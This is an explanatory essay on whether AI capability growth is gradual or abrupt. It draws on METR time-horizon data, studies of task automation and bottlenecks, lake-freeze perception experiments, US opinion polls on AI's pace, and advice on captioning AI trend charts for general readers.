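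Jones gives an example from Anthropic, where experienced staff used to answer colleagues' technical questions. Jones's chart, as Conffab describes it, shows how many answers people and AI gave each month. The AI line rose sharply from October 2024 and passed the human line by early 2025. Over those few months, the best models' general capability would have risen by only about 5 ECI points at the pace Epoch AI estimates for that period.

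The human line declined gradually, however, while the AI line rose steeply. Many of the questions AI answered were probably ones people wouldn't have asked a colleague. The count of answers also doesn't show how many were correct, and a company that makes AI is likely to adopt it unusually quickly. The case is good evidence that use can change within months, but weaker evidence that AI can replace a person's whole job that fast.

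Anthropic has since published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks, among other things, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI carries out. Campbell (2026) reports the figure for September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

### Many thresholds, one smooth total

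Many sudden changes can add up to a gradual one. Imagine 1,000 tasks, and suppose AI goes from failing to mastering each one within a single month. If these changes are spread evenly over ten years, AI masters about eight tasks a month, and the total rises in a straight line. If they are all packed into one year, it masters about 83 a month on average. For the economy as a whole, how widely the changes are spread over time matters more than how abrupt each one is. The number of farm horses fell over decades because the changes that replaced them were also spread out.

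Mertens and colleagues ran the largest test of this so far. They asked people with experience in each job to rate answers from 41 models to more than 6,000 tasks drawn from a US government database of occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers passed. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took a person ten times as long, and task length made no clear difference in roughly half of the job categories.

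Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits a pattern of broad, gradual progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to overtake people suddenly across large groups of tasks. They project that the best models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace. That is still fast, and it would affect all but a few kinds of office work.

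But a gradual average doesn't show that each task changes gradually. A middling average can come largely from tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails, as it did for GPT-5 in METR's tests. Mertens and colleagues gave each example to only five of their 41 models, so they couldn't follow every task through every generation. They also kept only tasks for which GPT-4 had estimated that AI would cut the time needed by at least 10%, which leaves out work where models had barely begun to help.

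A worker whose job consists mostly of one task could lose that job within months, even while the national total rises smoothly.

### Human bottlenecks

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and argues that even automating every task wouldn't cause a sudden change. In September 2026, Narayanan responded to people who had taken Anthropic's new chart as a sign of an approaching "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Narayanan said that handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, that automating tasks isn't the same as automating a whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress.

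Narayanan's main evidence is software engineering. In 2025, many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is still unclear whether the software's users are better off. Narayanan expects the same in other kinds of work, because AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving the necessary but hard-to-define work between tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

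Data from companies support the claim about software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms introduced AI agents, work piled up at code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more changes needed revision.

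If AI instantly does the work that used to take up a share s of a project's time, and people do the rest at their old speed, the project runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work makes the project twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

The formula supports Narayanan's view until automation is nearly complete, since automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed. But going from 98% to 99% automation also doubles it. A bottleneck delays the effect and can make it more abrupt when the bottleneck disappears. The disagreement is therefore about whether some of the work will always need people. Narayanan thinks it will, and considers this a good thing because it keeps people in control, but accepts that AI which improves itself without human involvement could break the pattern. *What will be left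 for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote, makes the same exception while arguing that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Some economists think the bottleneck is coordination. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, distinguish how well AI does individual tasks from how well AI agents work together. As Imas summarises the argument, what single agents can do has grown exponentially, but the economy has barely changed because organisations depend on coordination. Once coordination improves past a certain threshold, firms could grow far beyond their present limits. Imas expects AI to have visible effects on wages before employment.

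Mollick describes a similar pattern from conversations with executives. They say that in almost every company, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company as a whole has not. These are impressions, and nobody has measured the gains. If they are even roughly right, some small teams have already changed abruptly, while the company's overall productivity changes smoothly because it is difficult to coordinate everyone else.

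### How to tell the two pictures apart

How suddenly AI masters a task depends both on how fast the time horizon grows and on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's kind of curve, success falls steeply. With the slope of the invented model used earlier (β = 0.6), a given task goes from 10% to 90% success over about seven doublings of the time horizon, which takes a little over two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Mertens and colleagues found an even shorter doubling time, 2.7 months, but a much flatter curve. On their figures, the same change would take about 12 years.

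A better test would follow the same tasks through many generations of models, with each model attempting each task several times. If individual tasks flip from failure to success at around the same time, workers should expect sudden jumps in what AI can do. If the flips are scattered over many years, the total number of tasks AI can do will rise gradually, even though each task changes abruptly. The test would also have to include messy tasks from real jobs, because METR's tidy software tasks may be similar enough to exaggerate the clustering.

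The effect of bottlenecks shows in how output changes as AI takes over more of the work, and Anthropic is a natural test case. Drawing on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), AP (2026) reports that the company's AI development in autumn 2026 was around twice as fast as a year earlier. If Claude's 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times, so AI's help with work that people still lead, or something other than AI, must account for the rest. METR stresses that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations.

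If Narayanan is right, Anthropic's speed should rise only moderately even as Claude's share of the work approaches 100%, because the remaining human work will still limit it. If AI can take over that work too, most of the acceleration will come when the share is close to 100%, so a modest speed-up at 26%, or even at 80%, would not rule out a much larger one later.

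## Why does gradual change feel sudden or overwhelming?

Some of AI's sudden effects come from real thresholds, but people can also see a jump where there is none. They may also think AI is advancing faster than they would like, or feel overwhelmed by trying to keep up. These three reactions are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. A programmer who follows every new model may see only steady progress and still feel overwhelmed, while someone who tries a chatbot once a year may see a jump each time and not mind at all.

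Pollsters have often asked whether AI is moving too fast, and occasionally whether people feel overwhelmed. The best evidence on whether people see gradual change as sudden comes from experiments about climate change.

### A lake that froze or didn't freeze

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether a gradual trend makes a stronger impression when shown as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. They told 799 people in the United States about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen over in each of those winters.

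The researchers generated the graphs in 18 pairs. In each pair, the temperatures and the freezes had the same correlation with time, so neither graph showed a stronger trend. Both trends were gradual, and in the freeze data the chance of a freeze fell by the same amount every year, passing 50% at the midpoint.

Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. Among the 766 people analysed, the average was 7.5 with the freeze data and 6.6 with the temperatures. The gap was 40% of the typical spread between individual ratings (Cohen's d = 0.40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the freeze group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The freeze group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

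Liu and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 440 people, and again when they added a trend line to the temperature graph. With records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. However, they had picked these lakes for their strong freeze trends, so the temperature graphs may have shown weaker trends.

In another experiment, 392 people answered a direct question about changepoints, described as points with a "pronounced deviation from the typical pattern". Of those shown the freeze data, 73% saw a changepoint, compared with 56% of those shown the temperatures, although neither series contained one. The freeze group also agreed more closely on the year. But the illusion isn't limited to yes-or-no data, since more than half of the temperature group saw a changepoint too. Some of them may have meant a single unusually warm winter, which also fits the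 description.

Participants who saw a changepoint rated the impact of climate change higher than those who didn't or weren't sure (7.6 against 6.7). Liu and colleagues conclude that the illusion helps to explain why yes-or-no data makes a stronger impression, but the illusion probably explains only a small part of the effect. Even among people who saw a changepoint, ratings averaged 7.9 with the freeze data and 7.2 with the temperatures. The gap between the freeze group and the temperature group was about 0.7 points, and it would have shrunk by less than 0.2 if the freeze group had seen changepoints as rarely as the temperature group did.

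Liu and colleagues suggest several other causes. A yes-or-no graph takes less effort to read, and a winter without skating is more concrete, and may be more upsetting, than a small rise in temperature. To test whether the labels mattered, they showed people the same yes-or-no graph with either the original labels or the neutral labels "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The labels made a difference only when the trend was hard to see.

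### Why an ideal observer would see a jump too

To explain the illusion, Liu and colleagues built a model of an observer who applies the rules of probability perfectly. The model assumes that the series changes once, and calculates how likely each year is to be the moment of change:

P(change at i | data) ∝ P(change at i) · P(data up to i | θ1) · P(data after i | θ2)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The lake has a fixed chance of freezing, θ1, in each year up to year i, and a different fixed chance, θ2, after that. For temperatures, θ1 and θ2 are averages, and the model allows for random variation around them. Before it uses the data, the model treats every year as equally likely to be year i.

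Suppose the chance that the lake stays unfrozen rises steadily from 5% in the first winter to 95% in the tenth. The lake freezes in the first four winters, stays open in the fifth, freezes in the sixth and stays open in the last four. The steady rise that produced this exact record had a 3% chance of doing so. The same record would have had a nearly 7% chance if the lake had been certain to freeze through the fourth winter and then had a five-in-six chance of staying open each winter.

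So the sudden change fits the record better than the gradual change that actually happened, partly because we chose the sudden change's date and probabilities to match it. A simplified model, using the best-fitting probabilities for each possible date, gives a 72% chance that the change came after either the fourth or the sixth winter. The other seven possible dates share the remaining 28%.

The model finds less sharp changepoints in temperatures than in freezes because it can attribute a slightly warmer winter to ordinary variation. Across 30 simulated pairs of series, its probabilities were more concentrated on a few years for freezes than for temperatures. When Liu and colleagues made the model assume that temperatures varied much less than they really did, it found sharper changepoints in temperatures too.

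The observer is ideal only under the assumption that there was one changepoint, though. It infers where that changepoint was, so it can never conclude that the change was gradual. An observer who considered both possibilities might sometimes avoid the illusion. The model shows that someone who expects a jump can find one in gradual data without miscalculating, but it doesn't show that people reason this way.

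### How far does AI resemble the lake?

News about AI often reports a yes-or-no result, such as whether AI can pass an exam, beat a champion or prove a theorem. People's own experience is similar, because each attempt at a task either works or doesn't. If the success rate rises slowly, they will see mostly failures at first and mostly successes later, and they may well remember a particular month when AI "suddenly got good".

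But the lake went back and forth for decades, while AI usually keeps an ability once it has become reliable. On many tasks, AI also either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, as METR found when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly. If AI goes from always failing at a task to always succeeding, the jump in that task is real. People who notice it would be mistaken only if they concluded that AI in general had jumped at the same moment.

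News coverage makes that mistake easier to make. Reporters tend to write about tasks that AI has just mastered, and rarely about those it mastered earlier or still fails. Even if AI masters tasks at a steady pace, someone who hears about a new one each month will experience a series of breakthroughs.

Yes-or-no descriptions can also hide progress. If AI's success rate on a task rises from 1% to 40%, it is still true that AI can't do the task reliably. Someone who hears only that will be unprepared when the rate reaches 90%. Yes-or-no news could plausibly make AI progress seem more abrupt, but the lake experiments don't test this. Participants saw all 80 years at once, so later results couldn't catch them unprepared, and they rated the impact of climate change rather than its speed.

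### Looking at AI only occasionally

People who check on AI only occasionally see a larger change each time. If they extend what they have seen in a straight line, they also make larger errors about what comes next.

Suppose someone looks at AI at regular intervals, and the time horizon doubles n times between looks. It is now one hour. A straight line through the last two looks predicts 2 − 1/2^n hours for the next one, but the true figure will be 2^n hours. The prediction is therefore too low by a factor of

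2^n / (2 − 1/2^n) = 4^n / (2 · 2^n − 1)

The second column of the table assumes a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Doublings between looks | Time between looks | Last look | Now | Predicted | Actual | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 months | 30 min | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 1.3 |
| 2 | 7 months | 15 min | 1 hour | 1.75 hours | 4 hours | 2.3 |
| 3 | 11 months | 7.5 min | 1 hour | 1.9 hours | 8 hours | 4.3 |
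| 4 | 14 months | 4 min | 1 hour | 1.9 hours | 16 hours | 8.3 |

The straight line never predicts more than two hours, however long the gap, because it can at most double the latest value. Looking more often reduces the total error. Over three doublings, someone who looks after each one is wrong by a factor of 1.3 each time, which multiplies to 2.4, while someone who looks only once, at the end, is wrong by a factor of 4.3.

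The calculation assumes that people think of progress in minutes and extend it in a straight line. In experiments, people usually did somewhat better than that. Someone who thought in ECI points would make no error, because ECI has recently risen at a steady rate, but would still encounter a year's progress, about 14 points, all at once.

When AI can only succeed or fail at a task, its progress also looks more abrupt to people who check occasionally. Suppose its success rate rises from 10% to 90% over two years. Someone who tries the task once at the start and once at the end has an 81% chance of seeing a failure and then a success. Someone who tries it every month will probably see a mix of failures and successes for much of that time.

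Many Americans use AI too rarely to follow its progress first-hand. In June and July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% of US adults hadn't used AI in the past month, and another 45% had used it only once, twice or a few times. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% don't use chatbots and 24% use them every day. But neither survey measured how often people try new models. Even daily users may notice little progress if they keep asking questions that older models already answered well.

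Other people learn about progress mainly from the news. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 53% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month had still heard at least a moderate amount about it. Companies release models on particular dates, and news coverage tends to follow, so these people hear about even a smooth trend in steps. For example, there was alarm on social media after METR measured Claude Mythos in May 2026, though one case can't show how common such reactions are.

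There is some evidence, though not strong, against occasional attention being the main cause of surprise. If it were, people who know more about AI should be less surprised by it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of US adults said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. In the youngest generation, 64% said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, yet 54% of both groups said AI was moving faster than expected. The comparison is limited because people who rarely think about AI may not have had any expectations to begin with.

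### Getting used to gradual change

Gradual change can also cause too little alarm. In the fable, a frog in slowly heated water doesn't notice the danger until it is too late. Liu and colleagues apply this "boiling frog" idea to people who get used to a warming climate. They cite a survey in which many Floridians couldn't detect a rise in temperature over five years. Their beliefs and politics influenced their view of the risk more than temperatures did. This is a form of habituation, in which people treat each new state as normal and compare the next one only with it.

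People can get used to AI and still be surprised by it because they compare it with different things at different times. Someone who uses AI every week compares it with last week's version and notices little change, while someone who returns after a year compares it with what they remember. Even a person who is used to chatbots can be startled when AI first does part of their job. The surprise wears off as the new level becomes normal.

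American opinion since 2022 fits this combination fairly well. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks people how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in the summer of 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, while the best models' time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours. People seem to have reacted to the arrival of chatbots but not to the steady progress that followed.

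But people are at most partly getting used to AI, and some worries have kept growing. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Quinnipiac University found that the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. People also notice change when a question reminds them of an earlier time. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58% of voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different from just a few years ago.

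### What people mean by "too fast"

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said so in a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Gottfried and colleagues found 63% in February. YouGov found 71% in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 65% about three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

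| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Some of the differences come from people without an opinion. In February, for example, 16% said they weren't sure. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was 75% in February, 71% and 74% in the two middle polls, and 65% in September. The questions differed, so the fall may not be real. But there is no sign that the share rose during a year in which AI advanced quickly.

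These answers depend on how fast people want AI to develop as well as on how fast it is developing. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too quickly, though both groups were judging the same technology.

Many people thought science was making life change too fast long before today's AI. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018) shows that 53% of Americans agreed with this in 1979, 33% in 2004 and 51% in 2016. This statement is much broader than the questions about AI, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, some people who find AI too fast probably feel the same about change in general.

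Worry about jobs is another likely reason. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report on the September poll, quotes a truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. But in the early May poll, YouGov found that younger adults worried more about losing jobs they relied on, while older adults were more likely to say AI was moving too fast (79% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 64% of those under 30). According to Fortune, the September poll instead found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. We therefore can't learn much from age about how far worry about jobs explains these answers.

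Distrust may matter as much. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, about six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it. Someone who trusts neither the government nor the companies might want AI to slow down whatever its speed.

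People who say AI is moving "too fast" may also mean that it is moving faster than regulation. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed earlier surveys in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. She quoted a respondent who feared that AI would advance faster than society could regulate it. Either faster regulation or slower AI development would address that concern. Yam also said that 61% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Among the 57% who considered AI's risks to society high, the most common reason was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), while 17% mentioned loss of control over AI and 9% mentioned jobs.

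People who think AI is advancing too quickly don't necessarily expect it to become much more capable. In spring, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. For driving, 14% thought AI was already better and 22% expected it to be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Among respondents to YouGov's late May poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 17% thought it was better than people at thinking and reasoning, and 43% thought it was worse.

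### Feeling overwhelmed

Far fewer Americans say they feel overwhelmed by AI than say it is moving too fast. In its spring survey, YouGov asked 1,099 US adults to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list of ten. 14% chose "overwhelmed", while 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". If about 65% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, at most about a fifth of them would have chosen "overwhelmed".

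Among British workers, the feeling seems much more common. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026) reports that 61% of 2,900 full-time workers felt overwhelmed when it came to keeping up with the pace of AI development. The two surveys covered different countries and groups, but the difference in their questions probably explains much of the gap. A question about keeping up reminds people of what they haven't learned yet, which a list of ten feelings doesn't necessarily do.

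Workers can be overwhelmed by AI without being against it. In the same survey, 58% were optimistic about AI at work and 61% were overwhelmed, so at least 19% must have been both. Poor guidance may be part of the problem, because 60% said their employer had no AI guidelines or weren't sure whether it did.

People can feel more and more overwhelmed even if progress is steady. Suppose three new AI features a month matter to someone's job, and they have time to learn two. They will be 12 features behind after a year and 24 behind after two. But Henley Business School found that 61% felt overwhelmed in both 2025 and 2026, so the feeling hasn't become more common. Workers may limit the backlog by ignoring some new features. Nearly two-thirds said they sometimes chose not to use AI tools that were available to them.

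## How should AI trends be explained to a general audience?

People who write about AI explain its progress by telling a story about doubling, recalling the first weeks of COVID-19, putting an old result next to a new one, or showing a chart on two scales. Researchers have tested parts of these methods, mostly in studies of how people understand savings and epidemics. Their results support a few easy habits, such as giving a doubling time, but much of the other advice rests on professional experience or common sense.

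### Stories about doubling

In the pond story, water lilies double the area they cover every day and fill the pond on day 30. The pond is half full on day 29, but many people guess day 15, when the lilies cover about one part in 33,000 of it.

The story of the chessboard, with one grain of rice on the first square and double the number on each square after that, illustrates the same point. *Ten charts to understand the Exponential Age* is the 500th edition of a weekly newsletter. The first edition, in 2015, was named "Square 33" after the first square of the board's second half, where the author thinks the numbers become incomprehensible. The 500th edition still puts us there, which is another example of the moving knee: "We are in square 33." Every square, not just square 33, holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined. Square 5, for example, holds 16 grains, and the first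 four squares hold 15 in total.

Stories like these probably persuade people that doubling is powerful without making their estimates much better. Lessons about exponential growth had mixed results in experiments. But there is better evidence for two features of the pond story. Growth is given as a doubling time, and the reader has to work out when something will happen instead of how large it will be. The students in the Swiss epidemic experiment did better with both.

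A writer can explain doubling with task lengths and dates instead of the lily pond analogy. According to Faisal, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week in November 2026. A month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, is about two doublings away. If the length of task that models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month in summer 2027. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, it will reach a month in early 2028.

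The pond also has a fixed size, which people tend to forget when they apply the story to AI. The lilies have to stop spreading on day 30, when the pond is full. Nobody knows where the limit is for AI, so the story can show how doubling works but not how close AI is to that limit.

### The early weeks of COVID-19

Coast FM reports that many people in tech compare AI to the pandemic, because doubling turns small increases into huge ones. A British entrepreneur described this pattern as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything".

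Comparing AI trends to the spread of COVID-19 can help because readers remember the pandemic. In one experiment, correcting people's misunderstanding of how the coronavirus spread grew increased their support for social distancing, but the experiment didn't test whether remembering COVID-19 helps people judge other trends.

AI capabilities are also growing much more slowly than COVID-19 cases did early in the pandemic. In mid-March 2020, confirmed cases in Canada doubled in a little over two days, about 50 times as fast as METR's time horizon does now. At that pace, waiting a month for better evidence would have meant about 13 more doublings. A month at METR's recent pace adds about a fifth to the time horizon. Someone who takes the comparison literally may therefore wrongly conclude that there is no time to check the evidence about AI.

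AI progress and the spread of a virus also have different causes. A virus spreads because infected people infect others, while AI improves because companies spend more on it and researchers find better methods. Comparing AI to a virus also presents it as a threat before the writer has given any reason to see it as one. The comparison works best when the writer uses it only to show that steady doubling can go unnoticed for a long time, and mentions the difference in speed.

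### Before-and-after examples and Mollick's charts

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, is probably the best-known user of before-and-after examples. For years, he has asked image and video generators for an otter using wifi on an aeroplane. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026), which covers the time between his two books on AI, shows what the best image generator produced from that prompt 30 months earlier. Willison (2025) quotes a similar comparison, in which Mollick recalls being impressed by a machine's poem about otters and, less than 1,000 days later, debating statistical methods with an AI agent.

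Such examples have no axis to misread, and Mollick makes the comparison fairer by repeating the same request. But two examples show only that something changed, not whether the change was steady, accelerating or sudden. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to an earlier post by Mollick, asks how a series of pictures would look different if progress had been linear.

The choice of example matters even more. Mollick writes that AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving maths problems over the same period, but is still quite bad at long-form writing. A pair of examples from mathematics would leave readers with the opposite impression to a pair from novels, so a writer could show both.

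Mollick's charts, which he had Claude Opus 5.5 research and draw, vary in how much they show about the pace of progress. One shows that 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, and that 19 of them can run on a modern smartphone. That count can only go up, even if the best models stop improving, so the chart is better evidence of how widely GPT-4's level of ability has spread than of the pace of progress. For many readers, the most useful fact in the post may be that 19 of these models can run on a phone.

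Another chart shows that the cost of a correct answer on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen 750-fold, from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent. In experiments, people extrapolate shrinking numbers better than growing ones, so falling prices may be a good way to explain AI progress, although the experiments didn't use AI prices.

Mollick writes that AI time horizons doubled eight times, from a four-minute task in 2024 to 17 hours of work in April 2026. The arithmetic is right, since eight doublings of four minutes make 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. But Mollick counts from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which makes one doubling every 4.6 months. A reader who counts from spring 2024, when GPT-4 was about to lose its lead, will get one every three months. The 17-hour figure is also just above the level at which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

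Mollick then cites other studies that put the current figure at 17 weeks of work or more. A month later, METR's update put it at about one week. The studies may have measured different kinds of task, but a reader who remembers only "17 weeks" won't know that.

A more basic problem with the earlier post, according to *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, is that Mollick drew exponential curves through four benchmarks that have a maximum score of 100%. On GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human experts, the curve stood at 87% in early March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later. The critic is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for such a score. The critic also concludes that AI progress itself is slowing, but that doesn't follow, because scores have to level off as they approach 100% even if the models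 keep improving at the same rate.

### Two scales, or a switch

Flourish's *Linear vs logarithmic*, a guide from a charting software company, shows the same data, Apple's yearly revenue from 1996 to 2024, on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. It recommends linear scales for showing absolute differences and logarithmic scales for showing growth rates. Flourish's *When to use a logarithmic scale* warns that people don't always understand logarithmic scales, and Library Research Service's *Visualizing Data* says most people are unfamiliar with them.

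The experiments on COVID-19 charts broadly support this advice, but participants saw only one scale at a time. Showing the two charts side by side might offset the weaknesses of each, or readers might remember only the more dramatic one. Labeling the same two models on both charts and printing their values probably helps readers see that only the axis has changed.

METR's public page shows time horizons at both 50% and 80% success. Readers can step through the models and see each task as a dot coloured by how often the model succeeded. This is close to Fithian's recommendation to read time horizons together with plots that show how well the method fits the data. Some interactive versions of the chart also let readers switch between linear and logarithmic axes.

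Many people see only a screenshot of a chart, which leaves out the switches and the FAQ. Chart makers should therefore choose the starting view as if nobody will change it, and put the most important warning on the chart itself, as METR does with its notice about measurements above 16 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for people who work on policy, avoids the problem by printing separate charts for 50% and 80% success.

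### A caption from start to finish

Suppose an editor has a logarithmic chart of METR's results from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its only text is the title, "50% time horizon by release date". The chart leaves out the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used different tasks.

British public bodies have useful advice on what to add. Government Analysis Function's *Data visualisation* describes two titles as best practice, a headline with the main message and a formal subtitle that says what the data is. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, tells authors to keep text close to its chart and use the same wording in both. Following that advice, the editor could write:

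> *The software tasks AI can do have doubled in length every four to five months*
>
> Time a person needs for tasks that leading AI models complete half the time, March 2023 to February 2026. Each main step up the axis is ten times the last.
>
> In March 2023, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person 4 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so at tasks that take about 12 hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. A person needs about a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and about eight hours to speed up a program that analyses stock trades. The chart covers self-contained tasks, mostly in software, whose results a computer can check. It doesn't show how long AI can work alone, or how well it does jobs that depend on judgement or other people.

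The doubling time comes first because it is the most reliable number on the chart, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found. Thomas Kwa likewise says in his January note for METR (2026) that the slope of the trend mattered more than any one model's horizon. "Four to five months" covers both METR (2026)'s estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023 and the 4.5 months implied by the two models in the caption.

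The dates are included because the doubling time depends on the period measured. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Short Guide to Standard 9* (2025) asks publishers whether they are clear about how their statistics resemble and differ from related ones. Here, a publisher could add a sentence explaining that the familiar seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025.

The headline mentions software because people may copy it without the rest. It also uses "length" instead of "difficulty" because the figures measure how long tasks take people, not how hard they are. GPT-5 can do tasks that take people three hours, 5,400 times as long as the two-second tasks GPT-2 could do. The newsletter Understanding AI, the source of the eight-hour example, calls GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder".

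The two everyday examples help readers picture the task lengths, since few people know what a 12-hour software task involves. But the examples differ by a factor of 480 and the two horizons by a factor of about 200, so the caption also has to give the horizons. The caption doesn't state that either model completed these particular tasks. Models often succeed at a given task either every time or never, so the editor would have to check METR's data before writing "AI can now do this".

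The caption gives the uncertainty in hours because an error bar on a logarithmic axis makes it look small. It gives both ends of the range, 5 and 66 hours, because they are not equally far from the estimate of 12 hours. The lower end is less than half the estimate and the upper end is more than five times the estimate, so "12 hours, give or take" would be misleading. The range is a 95% confidence interval, a term the caption leaves out for a general audience but the editor could add in a note.

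The last two sentences address common misreadings instead of listing every limitation. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that people misread the chart because its measures are complex, and a long list of exceptions would add to that complexity. The sentence about the axis comes from the short lesson that the students in Vilnius received.

Parts of this caption have experimental support, but the caption as a whole is untested. An editor could test it by showing some readers the chart with the caption and others the chart without it, then asking both groups what a 12-hour horizon means and what they expect in a year.

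### Different formats for different purposes

The caption suits a reader who wants to know how fast the trend is moving. Readers with other questions may need a different format:

| Purpose | Suitable format | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading present levels | A few numbers with their ranges, or a linear chart | Readers of epidemic charts read values far better on a linear scale |
| Comparing growth rates | A logarithmic chart with a doubling time next to each line | The scale helped people match patterns but not rank doubling times; the labels are a plausible fix |
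| Anticipating the next few years | A doubling time, and dates for reaching certain levels | Tested with students and an imaginary epidemic; a range of dates is plausible but untested |
| Deciding what to do | Success rates on the reader's own tasks, with the cost of checking and of mistakes | Plausible, but not tested as a way of explaining AI |

A forecast should come with a range. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it being below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of it being above about 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. In November, METR measured a time horizon of about a working week on its new tasks, at the upper end of the range. Someone who had seen the range would have been much better prepared for that result than someone who had seen only "24 hours".

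A chart of the general trend may not help much with decisions, whether its scale is linear or logarithmic. A manager who wants AI to process invoices needs to know how often it gets that company's invoices right, how long it takes to check them and how much a mistake costs. The trend is useful mainly for deciding when to test again. At one doubling every four months, a year-old test is three doublings out of date.

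### Should a chart create urgency?

Some communicators want their charts to alarm people. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares people who dismiss AI forecasts to high-rise residents who think they can ride out a tsunami. It attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness".

There is a good case for this view. People underestimate exponential growth even when they have the numbers, and most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. Governments and schools take years to adapt, so a warning is most useful before the effects are obvious. A logarithmic chart can make rapid growth look modest, and a linear one isn't misleading, because the increases in hours really are getting larger.

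Critics reply that such charts make a contested future look inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute over whether advanced AI will transform society is largely about philosophy and history, and that technical expertise can't settle it. It traces the belief in an inevitable transformation to people who extended exponential trends. In 1909, for example, the historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal production doubled and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

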